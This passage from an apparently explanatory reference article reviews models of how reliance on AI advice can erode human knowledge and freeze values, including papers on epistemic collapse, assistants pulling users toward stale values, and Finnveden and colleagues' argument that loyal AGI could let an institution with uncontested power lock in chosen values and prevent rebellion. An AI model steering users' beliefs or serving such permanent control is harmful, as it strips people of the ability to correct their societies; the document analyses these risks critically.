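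The collapse is slow because knowledge is lost only by going out of date. If everyone in the example stopped making any effort, the chance of a correct general judgement would fall from 95 per cent to 63 per cent after ten generations and to 34 per cent after 50. Recovery can be much faster. If the stock of knowledge had fallen to 0.3 and people then gave up AI advice, it would be back above 3 within four generations. Reducing the AI's accuracy to 1.0 instead would not bring recovery once the stock was below 0.30, a case of hysteresis. The paper therefore recommends withholding AI advice until knowledge recovers, then allowing it again with a limit on its accuracy.

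At least in this example, the collapsed state therefore lasts only while people keep using accurate AI advice. Nobody has shown that the elasticity of effort is above 4 in any profession, and Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that compulsory training, as in medicine, keeps it lower. They cite evidence that activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow fell as people turned to AI tools, but activity would fall whether there were one stable state or two.

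In the basic model, the AI's advice also stays equally accurate while human knowledge disappears. If the advice got worse, people would have more reason to learn for themselves, which might stop the decline. In an extension, AI systems produce new general knowledge without human help, as they can in subjects with checkable answers. The lowest state then contains some knowledge instead of none. The people in this model know how little they know, so ignorance persists rather than a confident false belief.

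### A model with only one long-run state

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, combine human capacity *H*, the quality of available data *Q* and the capability of AI models *M*. With *u* for the share of thinking that people hand over to AI, and leaving out terms for outside help, the equations are:

dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH

dQ/dt = cH − dαuM

dM/dt = eQ − fβαuM

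All the other letters are positive constants. People gain capacity by thinking for themselves and lose it by handing tasks over. Their capacity improves the data, AI-written text makes the data worse, and better data improve the models.

The paper's printed equations don't support its claim that a high-capability state loses stability when *u* passes a critical value. For any fixed *u* above 0, the equations are linear and have exactly one resting state. That state is always stable, because in the equations for *Q* and *M* the trace (−fβαu) is negative and the determinant (edαu) is positive. The "critical threshold" in the paper's simulation is only the point where a smooth curve changes most sharply.

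With every constant set to 1, human capacity settles at (1 − u)/u, where u is the share of their thinking that people hand over to AI. Capacity is 4 when they hand over a fifth, 1 when they hand over half, and 0.25 when they hand over four fifths. If they go back from four fifths to half, capacity returns to 1, so the model has no lock-in.

The feedback loop is also incomplete, because neither *Q* nor *M* appears in the equation for human capacity. Two stable regimes might be possible if *u* depended on the other variables, for example if people handed over more of their thinking as their own capacity fell.

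### When conditions change and the assistant does not

Values can also persist because AI systems learn them too well. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, simulates 1,000 people who each have a personal assistant. The assistant forms a picture *M* of its user's values *V* and pulls the user toward that picture with strength α, which the paper calls alignment strength. Meanwhile the values that best suit current conditions, *E*, keep changing. For one user:

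dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

Here *w* is how fast people learn from their surroundings and λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture. If *E* moves at a constant speed, the user ends up trailing it by (α + λ)/(λw) times that speed. With the paper's default settings of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the user's values are 40 simulated steps out of date, compared with 20 without an assistant. At α = 0.5 they are 120 steps out of date. The distance between user and assistant is 10 steps at both values of α, so the user has no growing disagreement to notice.

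The paper also simulates a sudden change in conditions. People with α = 0.1 adapted fairly quickly, while those with α = 0.5 kept using their assistants throughout and were still far behind when the run ended 120 steps later. The paper describes this second group as trapped. By this reference's calculation from the equations and default settings, about 37 per cent of the original gap would remain at the end of the run for α = 0.5, compared with 6 per cent for α = 0.1, and both gaps would eventually close if conditions stopped changing. The assistant therefore slows adaptation a great deal without creating a second stable regime.

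The delay could spread to institutions if they follow public opinion. In a further version of the model, outdated values slow changes in laws and customs, which gives people less reason to update their values. If institutions respond to people as fast as people learn from their surroundings, society changes at half the speed it otherwise would, even without AI. With assistants, the fraction drops from a half to a third at α = 0.1 and a seventh at α = 0.5. The paper calls this "double stagnation".

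As a remedy, the paper proposes an assistant that weakens its pull and updates its picture faster when its user's values don't suit the new conditions. The assistant would need to know which values do. The model assumes that *E* is always the right direction, but the paper acknowledges that conditions may also change for the worse, and that attachment to older values could then protect human rights, for instance. The simulated population never changes, so the results apply only within a single generation.

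### Locking in values on purpose

The best-known arguments for much longer persistence mostly concern deliberate control. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. It argues that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue chosen values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

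The argument has three steps. First, digital copies can preserve detailed values almost perfectly. Second, AI systems could then act on those values without the competing wishes that human officials have, and the institution could reset any system whose values had changed or have several copies vote. For example, if each of five copies independently makes a given mistake 1 per cent of the time, a majority makes it about once in 100,000 cases. Third, an institution with uncontested military and economic power could prevent rebellion and rebuild after disasters.

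Finnveden and colleagues consider why past governments have not lasted. Foreign enemies defeated some, successors changed course when leaders died, new technology favoured new values, and supporters rebelled. They argue that a world government staffed by loyal AI systems could avoid all of these problems. They are least sure that AI systems can be made loyal, because nobody yet knows how to give them reliable values, and their claims are more about what is feasible than what is likely. They also mention evidence that ageing may matter less than people think. By one analysis, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

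Such an institution needs a group that knows what it wants to preserve and has the power to preserve it, which makes it very different from a company whose chatbot gradually changes its users' beliefs. Finnveden and colleagues allow that values might stabilise without much effort, but only if several conditions are all met, including the end of major new inventions, human immortality and AI systems that reliably pursue any goal they are given.

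In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill makes the broader claim that society is like molten glass, which people can still shape but which may soon set. He thinks slavery, for example, might never have ended without the early abolitionists. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls his claim that history moves from "early plasticity" to "later rigidity" contentious. Glass can set without anyone intending it, so the comparison also covers accidental lock-in. But in a later essay, part of Forethought's *Better Futures*, he lists two mechanisms for lock-in, which are that people will have greater control over the future and that fewer events will disrupt society.

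Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could produce societies that stay stable for billions of years. However, in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he lists lock-in among the weakest points of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), by Gabriel and Ghazavi, describes the case closest to the unplanned loop. It explains that technology can lock in values through its design and because changing course later is difficult. Designers sometimes intend this, but it can also happen because a system learned from biased data. This kind of lock-in doesn't require a world government, but there is no reason given to expect the values to last for millions of years.

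### What works against persistence

Physical evidence is the strongest restraint on factual errors. If a chatbot convinces a town that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes and the bridge collapses under a 30-tonne lorry, people will change their minds whatever the chatbot says next. Physical evidence corrects errors slowly, or not at all, when nobody tests the claims, such as those about distant history or the long-term effects of a diet.

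Rival systems help, as one did for Brooks, if their errors differ. This protection weakens if companies train their models on the same web pages, or on text that other chatbots wrote.

Each new generation gives a society another chance to drop an error, because children do not automatically share their parents' beliefs. But in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, knowledge can still collapse even though new people replace everyone in every period, because each generation starts with whatever knowledge the last one left. Children who learn history from the same AI systems as their parents might similarly inherit the same mistakes.

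Companies replace their models so often that no single version could keep its users' beliefs fixed for a generation. But a new model may still learn from old conversations, old ratings and web pages that earlier models helped to write, and stored memories can pass to it directly. Developers can stop this influence from carrying over by training on older or independently checked data, but they need to suspect a problem first.

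Political reform can end arrangements that once seemed permanent, as the abolition of slavery did. Governments can require independent audits, fund schools and libraries that do not depend on one company's system, or break up a monopoly. But reform usually needs public support, and the same AI systems may influence what the public wants. The double stagnation model describes this difficulty but leaves out courts, protest movements and foreign examples, which can all start a reform before most people support it.

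### Why values are harder to correct than facts

Physical events cannot refute a moral view, such as the view that people owe nothing to distant relatives. Gabriel and Ghazavi doubt that evidence and reason alone will settle moral disagreements. In the equations of *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, people catch up because *E* always pulls them toward the right values. The physical world can provide that pull for factual beliefs, but much of the pull on values has to come from other people. If those people use the same assistants, the pull may lead back to the values that the assistants already hold.

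Rival systems also help less with questions of value than with questions of fact. Engineers can settle a disagreement between two chatbots about a bridge by measuring the bridge, but there is no agreed way to settle one about duties to relatives. A user who sees the second kind of disagreement can learn that another view exists, but may prefer the chatbot that shares her own.

The difference is one of degree, since many values rest partly on facts. People who support a harsh punishment because they think it prevents crime may change their minds if it doesn't. Experience can also change values directly, for example when someone becomes a parent or makes friends with people they used to despise. So new generations and political reform can still change a society's values, but the new values may not be better.

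Persistence is not always harmful. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that it might be good to protect basic human rights for a very long time while leaving most other questions open to voting and moral reflection. A society that tried to prevent all lasting influence on its values would give up that protection.
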